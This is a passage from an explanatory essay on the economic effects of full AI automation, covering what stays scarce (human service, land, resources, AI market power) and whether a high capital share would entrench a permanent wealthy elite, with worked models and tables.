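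Economists expect smaller effects on work even if AI advances quickly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030. The typical forecast was that about 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. That would be a large decline, but most adults would still be in the labour force.

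Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

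Todd's comparison is a good reason to expect full automation earlier than the researchers did in 2023. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the economists, because it covers what AI can do and how much its makers earn. The effect on employment also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how much compute they can afford.

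## What stays scarce: human-made goods, land and market power

When machines make something abundant, its price falls, and buyers can spend more on things machines cannot make more of. Even under full automation, a great deal of income could therefore go to people who offer something only a person can provide, to owners of land and minerals, or to companies that keep competitors out. These groups differ in size, and some would keep their advantage much longer than others.

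### When abundance makes scarce things valuable

When a good becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they have less money left for scarce things. Suppose a household spends $60 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $40 on scarce ones, and the price of machine-made goods then falls by 90%. If the household buys five times as many, it spends $30 on them and has $70 left for scarce things. If it buys twelve times as many, it spends $72 and has $28 left.

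*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) derives the same result for a whole economy. In Song's model, automation raises the income of people who own something scarce only if total spending on automated goods falls. When everyone has the same tastes and wealth, spending falls if the value people place on one more unit of the automated good drops by more than half each time its quantity doubles.

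Computing's share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold, as Patel noted in a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. AI may have changed this. Patel added that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips existed and the world had far more of them.

### Goods that need a person

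Human-intrinsic goods are things people value partly because a person provides them, such as live performances. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage is limited by the cost of the compute that could replace them. That limit matters little to a pianist whose audience would not accept a machine.

Trammell shows how much difference this could make with an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

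utility = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so people could live well without any human work. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would add. That is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. If L stays at 1 because the number of people does not grow, labour's share of spending rises as machine-made goods multiply:

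| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more unit of human work | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the last row, people spend 99% of their money on something that provides only about 6% of their satisfaction. They already have almost as many machine-made goods as they can enjoy, so another one adds almost nothing to their satisfaction.

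Human work is also a luxury in this example. At K = 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while an extremely rich person spends around five-sixths of their budget on it.

Trammell thinks economic models usually underrate this possibility because they treat everything an economy makes as a single kind of output, which people can consume or turn into machines. If consumer goods require human work in such a model, so do machines, and a shortage of workers prevents machines from becoming abundant. In reality, robots might build more robots without human help while people still want human singers.

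### Why labour's share might fall anyway

Despite this example, Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods only to slow the decline in labour's share. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and anything under patent. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and about half of that goes to wages. Neither sector is close to dominating the economy, and their current sizes give no reason to expect performers to gain more than mine owners.

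Contests such as lawsuits could also absorb much of what machines produce. If the outcome of a lawsuit depends on each side's relative spending, both sides can double their use of AI lawyers without either gaining an advantage, and neither can safely stop. In the simplest case, legal spending stays a constant share of income however cheap the lawyers become. The share would fall if the evidence decided the case once both sides had enough lawyers. In an arms race where the larger force almost always wins, the share of income spent could rise indefinitely.

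Some people may also want more machines no matter how many they already have. One example is a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, and another might be someone trying to live for thousands of years. Such people would save more than others, so they would come to own most of the wealth, and they would spend very little of it on human work. Trammell writes that one such person could, in principle, drive capital's share of income to 100%.

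In the interview with Patel, Imas objected that people don't usually want wealth for its own sake, and that rich industrialists have historically wanted admiration and built libraries before they died. Trammell replied that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but they didn't take over the economy because their heirs or foundations spent the money.

Time is another limit. Most human-intrinsic goods take time to enjoy, and an hour at a concert is an hour away from something else. Trammell changes the formula to show the effect:

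utility = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time that they spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, any time spent on the human version makes the person worse off. With N at 2 and K at 1, the expression equals 1.26, so the person would refuse the human version even if it were free. Appetite, stamina and space at home impose similar limits. This argument is strongest for entertainment, where the alternatives could become extremely good, and weaker for a service such as comforting a dying parent.

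Trammell's most important objection is that people invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Singers still receive almost none of that money, because people now also want cars and smartphones. New products raise the ceiling of 10 in the first formula. If invention raised that ceiling in step with the quantity of machine-made goods, labour's share would fall from 9% at K = 10 to 1% at K = 100, instead of approaching 100%.

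Soft drinks have a similar history. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though the company could limit its supply and many people were attached to it. Competitors kept introducing new drinks rather than flooding the market with a single rival, so customers did not tire of the alternatives.

### The case for human service

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that demand for human service will remain a large part of the economy. This "relational sector", as Imas calls it, includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff as well as artists. Machines have long been able to make coffee, but Starbucks decided that automating more of the work and cutting staff had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Starbucks still says it will expand its use of AI wherever it helps staff and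 customers, according to Fortune (2026).

The general argument depends on how spending changes as people get richer. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

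Imas also thinks people want some things more when others cannot have them, a desire that growing wealth does not satisfy. In experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that other people, chosen at random, could not get it. People valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. They seemed to regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce.

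These experiments show that the preference exists, but they are weak evidence about whole industries. Someone who pays extra for an original print might still choose a robot nurse at a tenth of the price. Imas acknowledges that the necessary data do not exist, and suggests asking people how much more they would pay for a service if a person still did one part of it. For instance, a doctor might leave the paperwork and the diagnosis to machines but still explain the results to the patient.

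Imas writes that labour's share may fall but will not shrink to zero, and that the relational sector can stay substantial. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But employers pay most of these people because no machine can do the work. Nobody knows how many would keep their jobs if customers could choose an equally capable machine.

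In a comment on the essay, Trammell pointed out that since the Dark Ages, rich people have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than poor people have. People are now hundreds of times richer, but the share spent on performers is still close to zero. Billionaires' spending today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because by then there will be new things to want. This is good evidence about performers but weaker evidence about nursing and teaching, where societies have always needed people to do the work and so could not tell how much they also preferred them.

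Laws and customs could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might keep human even if machines could do them. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. They add that these jobs might not last. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people would be hard to justify, and customers might be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

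### A living for many or for a few stars

Even a high labour share could leave most people with very little if a few workers earn most of it. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. A recording or broadcast can reach millions of people for little more than it costs to reach a thousand, so most of the audience can choose the performer they like best. A nurse or childminder can look after only a few people at a time, so many others can earn a living from the same work.

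If the economy grew tenfold, labour received 20% of income and everyone earned the same from work, each person would earn twice today's average income per head. With the same growth and labour share, but nine-tenths of all earnings going to the top 1%, the other 99% would earn on average about a fifth of today's income per head, or roughly a third of what people now earn from work.

Trammell accepts that labour's share might not fall to zero, but notes that the earnings of a few top entertainers could keep it above zero while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. Imas expects a broader group to benefit, and tells people who worry that they are not artists, "You don't need to be Picasso." Imas is probably right if the demand is mainly for care, teaching and hospitality, but Trammell's scenario would apply if it is mainly for entertainment.

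### Ricardo's theory of rent

The best-known explanation of why landowners can earn money without producing anything comes from Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo defined rent as what a tenant pays for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", and distinguished it from the return on capital the landlord has paid for, such as barns and drains.

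According to Ricardo, land earns no rent while plenty of fertile land lies unclaimed. Suppose the best land produces 100 sacks of wheat and the next best produces 80 for the same work and equipment. Once demand grows enough that farmers start using the second kind, they will pay up to 20 sacks a year to use the first. If demand grows further and they start using land that produces only 60 sacks, the rent on the best land rises to 40, even though its owner has done nothing to make it more productive.

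Malthus, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent* (1815), compared the soil to a great number of machines with very different natural powers. Farmers cannot copy the best field, which makes land different from ordinary capital. If someone invents a better loom, manufacturers can copy it until every weaver has one, and competition then passes the benefit to people who buy cloth.

### If land, energy and minerals became the bottleneck

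Machines need land, electricity and minerals. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of such resources eventually lowers wages even if people always keep some tasks. Each new machine has fewer resources to work with and adds less output than the last, until it earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return savers demand for waiting. Investors then stop adding machines, but automation keeps spreading to more tasks. Workers end up competing directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

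Natural resources currently account for less than 5% of the world's income, according to Eden and Kuruc (2024) in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. This share has shown no trend over the past half-century, although the world's population doubled. It covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture but not urban land, so the share for all land and resources is higher.

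Eden and Kuruc regard this as strong evidence that the share will not grow much, but they are considering human populations not far outside the historical range. Robots could multiply far beyond it. What would happen then depends on how easily machines and labour can replace natural resources. The formula below is a simple way to see this. X is the combined number of machines and people, who do the same work equally well, and M is the fixed supply of resources:

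Y = [0.05 × M^ρ + 0.95 × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

M and X both start at 1, so resources receive 5% of income. Technology does not improve. The elasticity σ now measures how easily work can replace resources:

| Machines and people | Elasticity | Resource share | Resource owners' income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 1 | 5% | 9 times as high | 11% lower |
| Ten times as many | 0.5 | 34% | 48 times as high | 52% lower |
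| A hundred times as many | 1 | 5% | 79 times as high | 21% lower |
| A hundred times as many | 0.5 | 84% | 282 times as high | 97% lower |

A stable share in the past is consistent with an elasticity of about 1, but also with a lower elasticity if people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. The past share is therefore not enough to determine which row to expect.

The gains from a higher resource share would go first to landowners, mining and energy companies, and governments that own underground resources. In several oil-rich countries, such as Kuwait and Libya, income from natural resources has at times exceeded half of GDP. Trammell and Patel think countries with the resources an automated economy needs could still catch up with richer ones, while countries that have relied on cheap labour could not. Most homeowners would gain little because they own little land. Trammell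 and Patel write that land could eventually become much more valuable everywhere if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world.

The effect of rising land rents on inequality would depend on who already owned the land. In Song's model, each person's share of a scarce good is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset. If the weights are equal, someone with 2% of the other purchasing power and 10% of the land gets 6% of the good. Rising rents would therefore widen the gap in a country where the rich own the land, but could narrow it where poor farmers do. For the same reason, dividing land equally could increase inequality if land was the only thing poor people owned.

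### Whether scarcity could push people below subsistence

Matthew Barnett thinks scarce resources will probably eventually reduce wages below what a person needs to survive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he puts the chance at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Barnett argues that AI workers might at first multiply faster than factories, railways and other equipment, leaving each worker with less to work with. Better technology could offset this, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, Barnett expects land and energy to limit production, and more AI workers to mean lower wages.

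Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages. If pay fell too low, people died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. If AI can replace every worker, this floor disappears. Wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may need less energy than a person to do the same work. AI owners could also outbid farmers for land and make food expensive.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell agrees that wages fall if machines replace people perfectly and resources run short, but considers the effect of resources weak because their share of output is small. The first and third rows of the table support this. A 21% fall in pay would hurt a worker who earned $100 a day and needed $20 to live, but would still leave $79. Trammell limits this judgement to economies "not too far from current margins", though, and an economy with a hundred times as many workers would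 be very far from them. In the last row, the same worker would earn $3 a day, and technology would have to become more than 30 times as productive to restore the old wage.

Predicting a collapse within 20 years is much harder to justify than predicting one in the distant future. Energy could be expensive for a while because power stations and grid connections take years to build. But companies can keep adding solar panels for a very long time before they run out of sunlight or space.

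Barnett's prediction is only about wages. He does not expect people to starve, because they could live on dividends, government payments or charity. People who owned nothing and received a fixed sum of money would be in danger, because food prices could rise while their payment did not. Someone who owned even a modest share of the world's land would gain from the same scarcity.

### Market power in AI

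Companies can also create scarcity. In a November 2026 speech at Yale, Barr said that if AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, and small businesses would benefit (Reuters, 2026). If they do not, the gains will go increasingly to the owners of a few winning companies. Barr did not predict which would happen.

In the interview with Patel, Imas made a similar comparison between electricity and social media. Almost everyone uses both, but the benefits of electricity went mostly to its users, while social media platforms kept much of the profit. The comparison needs care because governments regulate what electricity monopolies can charge, and AI companies face no such limit.

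So far, the clearest profits have gone to Nvidia, which sells the chips and has recently kept more than half of its revenue as net income. Some of this is a normal return on capital and research, but such a high margin suggests that customers have few good alternatives.

These profits may not last. Song simulates two kinds of compute scarcity. In the first, the amount of compute is fixed, but technology keeps making each unit more productive while demand for its output stays the same, and income from owning compute falls almost to zero. In the second, compute strictly limits AI output to less than people want, and income from owning it rises by about a third. A fixed number of chips therefore does not guarantee high profits unless demand keeps exceeding what they can do.

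Companies that develop AI models have a different problem, because others may quickly catch up. In the interview with Patel, Imas considered a world in which models that anyone can download are six to nine months behind the best ones. In that case, a company has less than a year to charge a high price for a new ability before customers can get something similar from any firm with enough chips. Imas said even human-level AI would then soon be available to everyone.

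A short gap does not guarantee low profits. The best open models exist because a few companies choose to publish them, and those companies could stop. A lead of a few months would also matter more if progress accelerated. Patel mentioned that a leader might pull further ahead by using AI to improve AI or by building models that learn from each job they do. Free models still need chips and electricity, so competition between developers may move profits to the owners of data centres.

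*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives two reasons why AI owners' share of income could rise as automation spreads. They may gain the power to raise prices, and AI companies may stop selling tools to other firms and do the whole job themselves. For example, an AI developer might sell a $10 service to an accountancy firm that charges its client $100. If the developer replaced the firm, it could collect the entire $100. The simulation only approximates this second effect, because it does not model competition between the old and new firms. Several AI companies offering the same service could push its price down towards $10.

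A few companies can dominate a market while many people own their shares. Trammell argued in the interview that having fewer leading AI companies might be safer, since each could slow down, and that their profits would still reach many people if ordinary savers owned the shares. Ordinary savers currently own few shares of any kind.

### Which rents competition can remove

High profits attract imitators. A rival can design another chip, train another model or hire away the people who know how, and patents expire after about twenty years. New competitors push the price down until only a normal profit remains. This can take a long time, especially if the leading company buys its rivals or customers find it expensive to switch, but there is no physical limit on the number of competitors.

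High land rents attract buyers too, but the buyers cannot make more land. They bid up its price, and the existing owners gain. Rents can still fall if, for instance, farmers grow more on each acre or better transport opens up cheaper places to live. The supply of oil and minerals is limited, but less fixed than the supply of land, since high prices encourage people to look for new deposits and substitutes.

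AI profits are therefore a less secure basis for a permanent elite than land, as long as other companies can enter the market. But someone who makes a fortune from a brief lead in AI can buy land with it, and will still own the land after competitors catch up.

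## Whether a high capital share produces a fixed elite

Even if the owners of capital received all income, the same families would not necessarily remain the richest. How long they did would depend on how much they saved, what returns they earned and whether people without capital could still acquire some. Full automation would remove wages, which have been the main way for newcomers to build wealth. Rich families who spent too much would also have no wages with which to rebuild theirs.

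### Piketty's mechanism

Piketty compares r, the yearly return on capital, with g, the growth rate of the economy. If r is 5% and g is 1%, a family living off its investments can spend four-fifths of its income and its fortune will still grow as fast as the economy. If it spends less, its fortune grows faster than the economy. Rich families tend to save a larger part of their income than others and to earn higher returns, so capital becomes more concentrated until a war, a heavy tax or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

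Trammell and Patel think that in the past, when capital grew faster than the workforce, returns on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality between capital owners and workers. That correction disappears if machines no longer need workers.

Full automation would also change what it takes to stay rich. If all income comes from capital, the economy's growth rate equals the return on capital multiplied by the average fraction of income that people save. With a 20% return and a 50% saving rate, the economy grows by 10% a year. The return exceeds the growth rate as long as people consume anything, but this alone doesn't increase inequality, because a family with average saving and returns keeps the same share of total wealth.

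A family in this economy must save half its income to maintain its share of total wealth, compared with a fifth in the earlier example. If it still saved only a fifth, its wealth would grow by only 4% a year and its share would halve in about 12 years.

### When inequality would level off

According to Trammell and Patel, income inequality would stabilise after full automation if four conditions held:

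- everyone faced the same tax rate;
- nobody suffered a shock to their wealth;
- everyone saved the same fraction of their income;
- everyone earned the same return.

They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at about 0.95, the level a country would have if 5% of its people shared all the income equally and the other 95% received nothing. The number is a guess, and it is higher than the Gini for wealth as a whole because they expect company shares, which few people own, to gain more from automation than ordinary houses.

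*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which the share of income going to physical capital, such as computers and robots, approaches 100%, while ownership of each kind of asset stays as unequal as before. Inequality rises as income moves from labour, which is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, to assets that few people own. It stops rising once the move is complete. The model assumes that inequality of ownership stays constant and does not derive this from how people save.

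Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing because the third and fourth conditions will probably fail.

### Unequal saving

Suppose two families have equal fortunes and both earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of its income, so its fortune grows by 18% a year. The other saves 50% and grows by 10%. After 50 years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. At a return of 5%, the same saving rates would make it only 2.6 times as rich. The high returns expected under full automation would therefore make differences in saving much more important.

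The second family has lost its place in the ranking, even though its fortune is 117 times its original size.

Differences in saving can also change which families are richest. If the family that saves 50% started ten times as rich as the other, it would lose its lead after about 33 years. Even a thousandfold lead would last only 98 years. Unequal saving therefore produces a hereditary elite only if the same families save the most for generations. Trammell and Patel accept this, and predict that the world will belong to those among the initially rich who save the most.

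For people with very little capital, the ability to save depends on how much they have as well as on their habits. Suppose a family needs $20,000 a year to live on, has no wages and earns 20% on its capital. With $100,000, it can just support itself. With $110,000, it can reinvest a little each year, and after 13 years it has about $207,000. A family with $90,000 has to sell some of its capital every year and runs out in the thirteenth year, although it spends no more than the others.

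Balboni and colleagues found a similar threshold in Bangladesh, but the households there could also work. Under full automation, a family that fell below the threshold would need a gift or a government payment to get back above it. A high return on capital would not help the roughly one quarter of Americans who, according to Trammell and Patel, have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Unequal returns and risk

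Only large investors can afford the fixed costs of some investments, such as the cost of investigating a private company. Trammell and Patel think extreme inequality could strengthen large investors' advantage. Companies pay to list on the stock market so that they can raise money from the public. If a few people owned nearly everything, hardly any company would pay that cost "to get access to everyone else's nickels". Small savers would then lose access to the fastest-growing firms, unless funds that pooled their money could invest in the same deals as the rich.

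Returns could also differ because rich people are more willing to accept uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Kasa and Lei model investors who don't know the true odds they face and protect themselves against being wrong. Wealthier investors put a larger fraction of their money into uncertain assets with higher average returns. Their wealth grows faster, so they buy still more of these assets. This feedback increases inequality and makes it rise more quickly.

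However, taking more risk does not always help. An asset might have an equal chance each year of gaining 80% or losing 50%. Its average return is 15%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90, so someone who puts everything into it will typically lose about 5% a year. Someone who keeps 37.5% of their wealth in the asset and the rest in cash, restoring that split every year, will typically gain 2.8%.

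That split follows the Kelly rule, a formula for investing that maximises long-run growth in wealth. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone has the same opportunities and saves at the same rate, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. A small investor can follow the rule too, so this result does not favour the rich. But if all its followers hold the same portfolio, their fortunes rise and fall together, so none of them overtakes another. A person who starts far behind can catch up only by taking bigger risks, which will probably bankrupt them.

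### How luck alone concentrates wealth

Economists often explain large fortunes with random-growth models, in which luck raises or lowers each person's wealth by a percentage. In a simple example, 1,024 families start with equal wealth, and in each generation every family tosses a coin to decide whether its wealth doubles or halves. After ten generations, on average, one family would have won all ten tosses and ten families would have won nine. These eleven families, about 1% of the total, would own 38% of the wealth, although they were no more skilled or careful than the rest.

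The same luck also produces turnover. About half of the eleven families will lose the next toss, and some families just below them will win. But the fortunes spread further apart as the game continues. After 20 generations, the richest 1% of a large population would own about 68% of the wealth, and one loss would be less likely to remove a family from the top.

Real distributions don't spread out forever in this way, so random-growth models need something to limit the spread. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, consider two possibilities. People at the top may die or retire and be replaced by newcomers with less, or a floor may stop people from falling too far. The overall distribution can then stabilise while individuals continue to move within it.

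Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu (2011) applied this idea to families in *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy in Economies with Finitely Lived Agents*. In their model, parents leave bequests, and returns on investment vary from one generation to the next. Luck with investments, rather than with wages, determines the size of the largest fortunes in the model. This suggests that great fortunes could still rise and fall without wages, as long as families' returns still differed.

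Gabaix and colleagues found that top incomes in standard models grow too slowly to match the rise in top American incomes since the 1970s. They produced faster growth by assuming either that some people belong to a type whose income grows unusually fast for years, or that income growth depends on how much a person already earns. They report that the same reasoning applies to wealth.

Trammell and Patel's argument has both of these features, since some families persistently save more and rich investors earn higher returns. Concentration could therefore plausibly rise quickly after full automation. How long a particular family stayed at the top would depend on whether its children were also of the type whose wealth grows fast.

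### What determines the top share and what determines turnover

Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, derives a simple formula for wealth inequality at the top:

η = (r − g − τ − α) / (n + d)

top 1%'s share of wealth = 100^(η − 1)

Here τ is the yearly tax on wealth, α is the fraction of their wealth that people consume each year, n is population growth and d is the death rate. The numerator is how fast a living person's wealth grows relative to the average, and the denominator is the rate at which new people join the population. Inequality is high when fortunes grow quickly or have a long time to grow.

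Suppose the numerator is 1% and both n and d are 1%. Then η is 0.5 and the richest 1% own 10% of the wealth. If people live twice as long, so that d falls to 0.5%, η rises to 0.67 and the richest 1% own 22%.

Jones warns against relying on such calculations, because the return and people's saving would also respond. In one version that includes these responses, η equals n / (n + d) and a wealth tax has no effect on it. If the population stopped growing in the example above, η would be 1 under the first formula, meaning the richest own everything, and zero under the second, meaning there is no inequality. The common belief that smaller families concentrate wealth is therefore much less certain than it sounds. In both versions everyone also inherits the same amount, so the model has no dynasties.

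*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) separates concentration from turnover more clearly. In its model, every fortune has the same chance, p, of disappearing each year. This chance represents all the ways families lose their money, such as dying without heirs or spending everything. A family that loses its fortune still earns wages and starts saving again.

Surviving fortunes grow relative to the economy at a rate of p multiplied by the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after depreciation. To find η, one divides this growth rate by p, the rate at which fortunes end. The two p's cancel, and η equals the net capital share:

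| Net capital share | Fortunes that end each year | Top 1%'s share of wealth | Fortunes still intact after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| 90% | 1% | 63% | 61% |
| 90% | 4% | 63% | 13% |

Wealth in this table includes the value of people's future wages. In the model, the top share depends only on the capital share, and turnover depends only on how often fortunes end. A higher capital share therefore concentrates wealth without making families keep it any longer. How often fortunes end doesn't affect the top share because two effects cancel exactly. When fortunes end less often, each has longer to grow, but families also accumulate more capital, which lowers its return and makes each surviving fortune grow more slowly.

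The basic model produces far too little inequality, with an η of about 0.2 compared with roughly 0.7 in data on top incomes. Moll and colleagues get close to the measured figure by adding investment risk. In this version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounts for about 75% of the measured rise in η for American incomes. They also estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points over the period, even though safe interest rates fell.

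The separation depends on wages, because families who have lost everything use them to start again. Without wages, fortunes would still end but no new ones would form, so the top group would shrink. If 2% of fortunes ended each year, about 130 out of 1,000 would remain after 100 years and 18 after 200.

Full automation would also change who receives the money an heir wastes. Today some of the price of a yacht goes to the workers who build it, and they can save part of their wages. Under full automation, nearly all of it would go to the owners of the machines and materials.

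### A simulation of wealth after automation

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* applies random growth to an economy in which the share of tasks done by capital rises from 50% to about 95%. It follows 2,000 simulated people for 600 periods. They spend 85% of their income from work and 35% of their income from capital. Their returns on wealth differ, and a person with good returns in one period tends to have them in the next. The spread of returns comes from Norwegian data by Fagereng and colleagues. In each period, 2% of people die, and newcomers with little wealth replace them.

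Without any taxes or transfers, wealth inequality depends heavily on how much returns differ:

| Spread of returns (standard deviation) | Wealth Gini | Top 1%'s share | Top 10%'s share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

In all three cases inequality eventually stabilises, but this does not refute Trammell and Patel's prediction, because the simulation leaves out most of what drives it. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.6, so machines cannot fully replace workers. New people continually become owners by saving from their wages. Nobody is permanently a better investor, because half of any advantage in returns fades within about eight periods.

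The simulation also assumes turnover. At a replacement rate of 2% per period, only 36% of the original people remain after 50 periods, and those who are replaced don't pass their wealth intact to heirs. The results are useful evidence that unequal returns can produce realistic wealth concentration without differences in thrift, but they provide almost no information about whether families would keep their fortunes under full automation.

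### Losing the wage route to wealth

The economist Nicholas Kaldor assumed in 1955 that people save different fractions of wages and profits, and Luigi Pasinetti added in 1962 that workers who save come to own capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) builds on both ideas. It examines whether income from machines and artificial labour could be enough to finance their continued growth, so that the economy would no longer need workers' savings.

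A small example in the spirit of Pasinetti's model shows how much wages matter. Suppose total income is 100, capital is worth 500, and the economy grows by 3% a year. Workers save 10% of everything they receive. A separate group lives entirely off capital and saves just enough to keep its own capital growing by 3%. In the long run:

workers' capital = (10% of wages) / (3% − 10% of the return on capital)

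| Wages as a share of income | Workers' share of capital | Workers' share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 82% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With wages at 25% of income, workers still own a third of the capital and receive half of all income. Without wages, their capital grows by 2% a year in an economy growing by 3%, so their share of the capital shrinks towards zero. They could keep their share if they saved 15% of their income, as the other group does in the case without wages. Wages therefore allow people who save relatively little to remain owners.

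Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff (2012) describe a related danger in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*. In their model, young people save part of their wages and live on the proceeds in old age. Better machines replace young, unskilled workers and enrich older people, who own machines and have skills. The young earn less, so they save and invest less, which leaves the next generation with less capital and lower wages. Each generation can be poorer than the one before, even as technology improves.

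Sachs and Kotlikoff also show that the government could make every generation better off by taxing the winners and passing some of the gains to the young. Capital keeps growing in Trammell and Patel's forecast, unlike in Sachs and Kotlikoff's downward spiral, but in both, young people can no longer acquire capital by working and come to depend on what older people give them.

### Inheritance, trusts and longer lives

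Trammell and Patel expect rich families to place tighter restrictions on how heirs use their inheritance under full automation, because heirs who wasted a fortune could not earn it back. European aristocrats used to restrict heirs with the fee tail, which kept land in the family by preventing the current holder from selling it. Most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago, but modern trusts can achieve much the same thing. AI could strengthen these trusts if people can build AI trustees that reliably follow a founder's instructions for centuries.

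Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation earning 5% a year therefore can't grow from its returns, but one earning 20% could still grow by about 15% a year. Much of the world's wealth might then belong to institutions rather than families. The people who ran them would have great power, but they would not necessarily be the founders' descendants.

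Longer lives would keep wealth in the same hands for longer. If a parent's fortune grows by 18% a year, living another 30 years makes it about 143 times larger. The children might be poor for most of their lives and then become extremely rich when they inherit. Trammell and Patel think parents would probably avoid this by giving away more while they were alive. If owners never died, careless heirs would never inherit their wealth.

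Dividing estates among heirs works against a permanent elite, but slowly. Splitting a fortune between two children every 30 years reduces each heir's wealth by the equivalent of 2.3% a year. This would break up a fortune that only kept pace with the economy, but it would have little effect on a family whose wealth was growing eight percentage points faster than other people's, as in the saving example.

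Families that keep most of their money in one company are more vulnerable to a failed investment. They can protect themselves by spreading their money more widely, but they then give up the chance of exceptional gains.

New companies have so far done more than either of these to bring new people to the top. A successful start-up often takes customers from established firms while it is still private, which means that much of the gain goes to its founders and early employees. Trammell and Patel argue that this source of turnover will disappear when the entrepreneurs are machines that people own and pass on to their heirs. New firms would still ruin old ones, but the profits would go to people who already had capital. Newcomers could no longer rise through their own work or ideas, though existing owners could still overtake one another by backing different firms.

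### Whether poor countries could still catch up

The same argument applies to countries. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. The poorest countries had plenty of workers who produced little, and could raise output quickly by importing existing equipment and methods. A country with a tenth of another's income per person would catch up in about 119 years if it grew by 4% a year and the richer country by 2%.

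Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse these gains. Abundant labour would no longer be an advantage if machines could replace it. If two countries then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the one that started with ten times as much capital per person would stay ten times as rich. The poorer country might still grow very fast, and its people might share in that growth.

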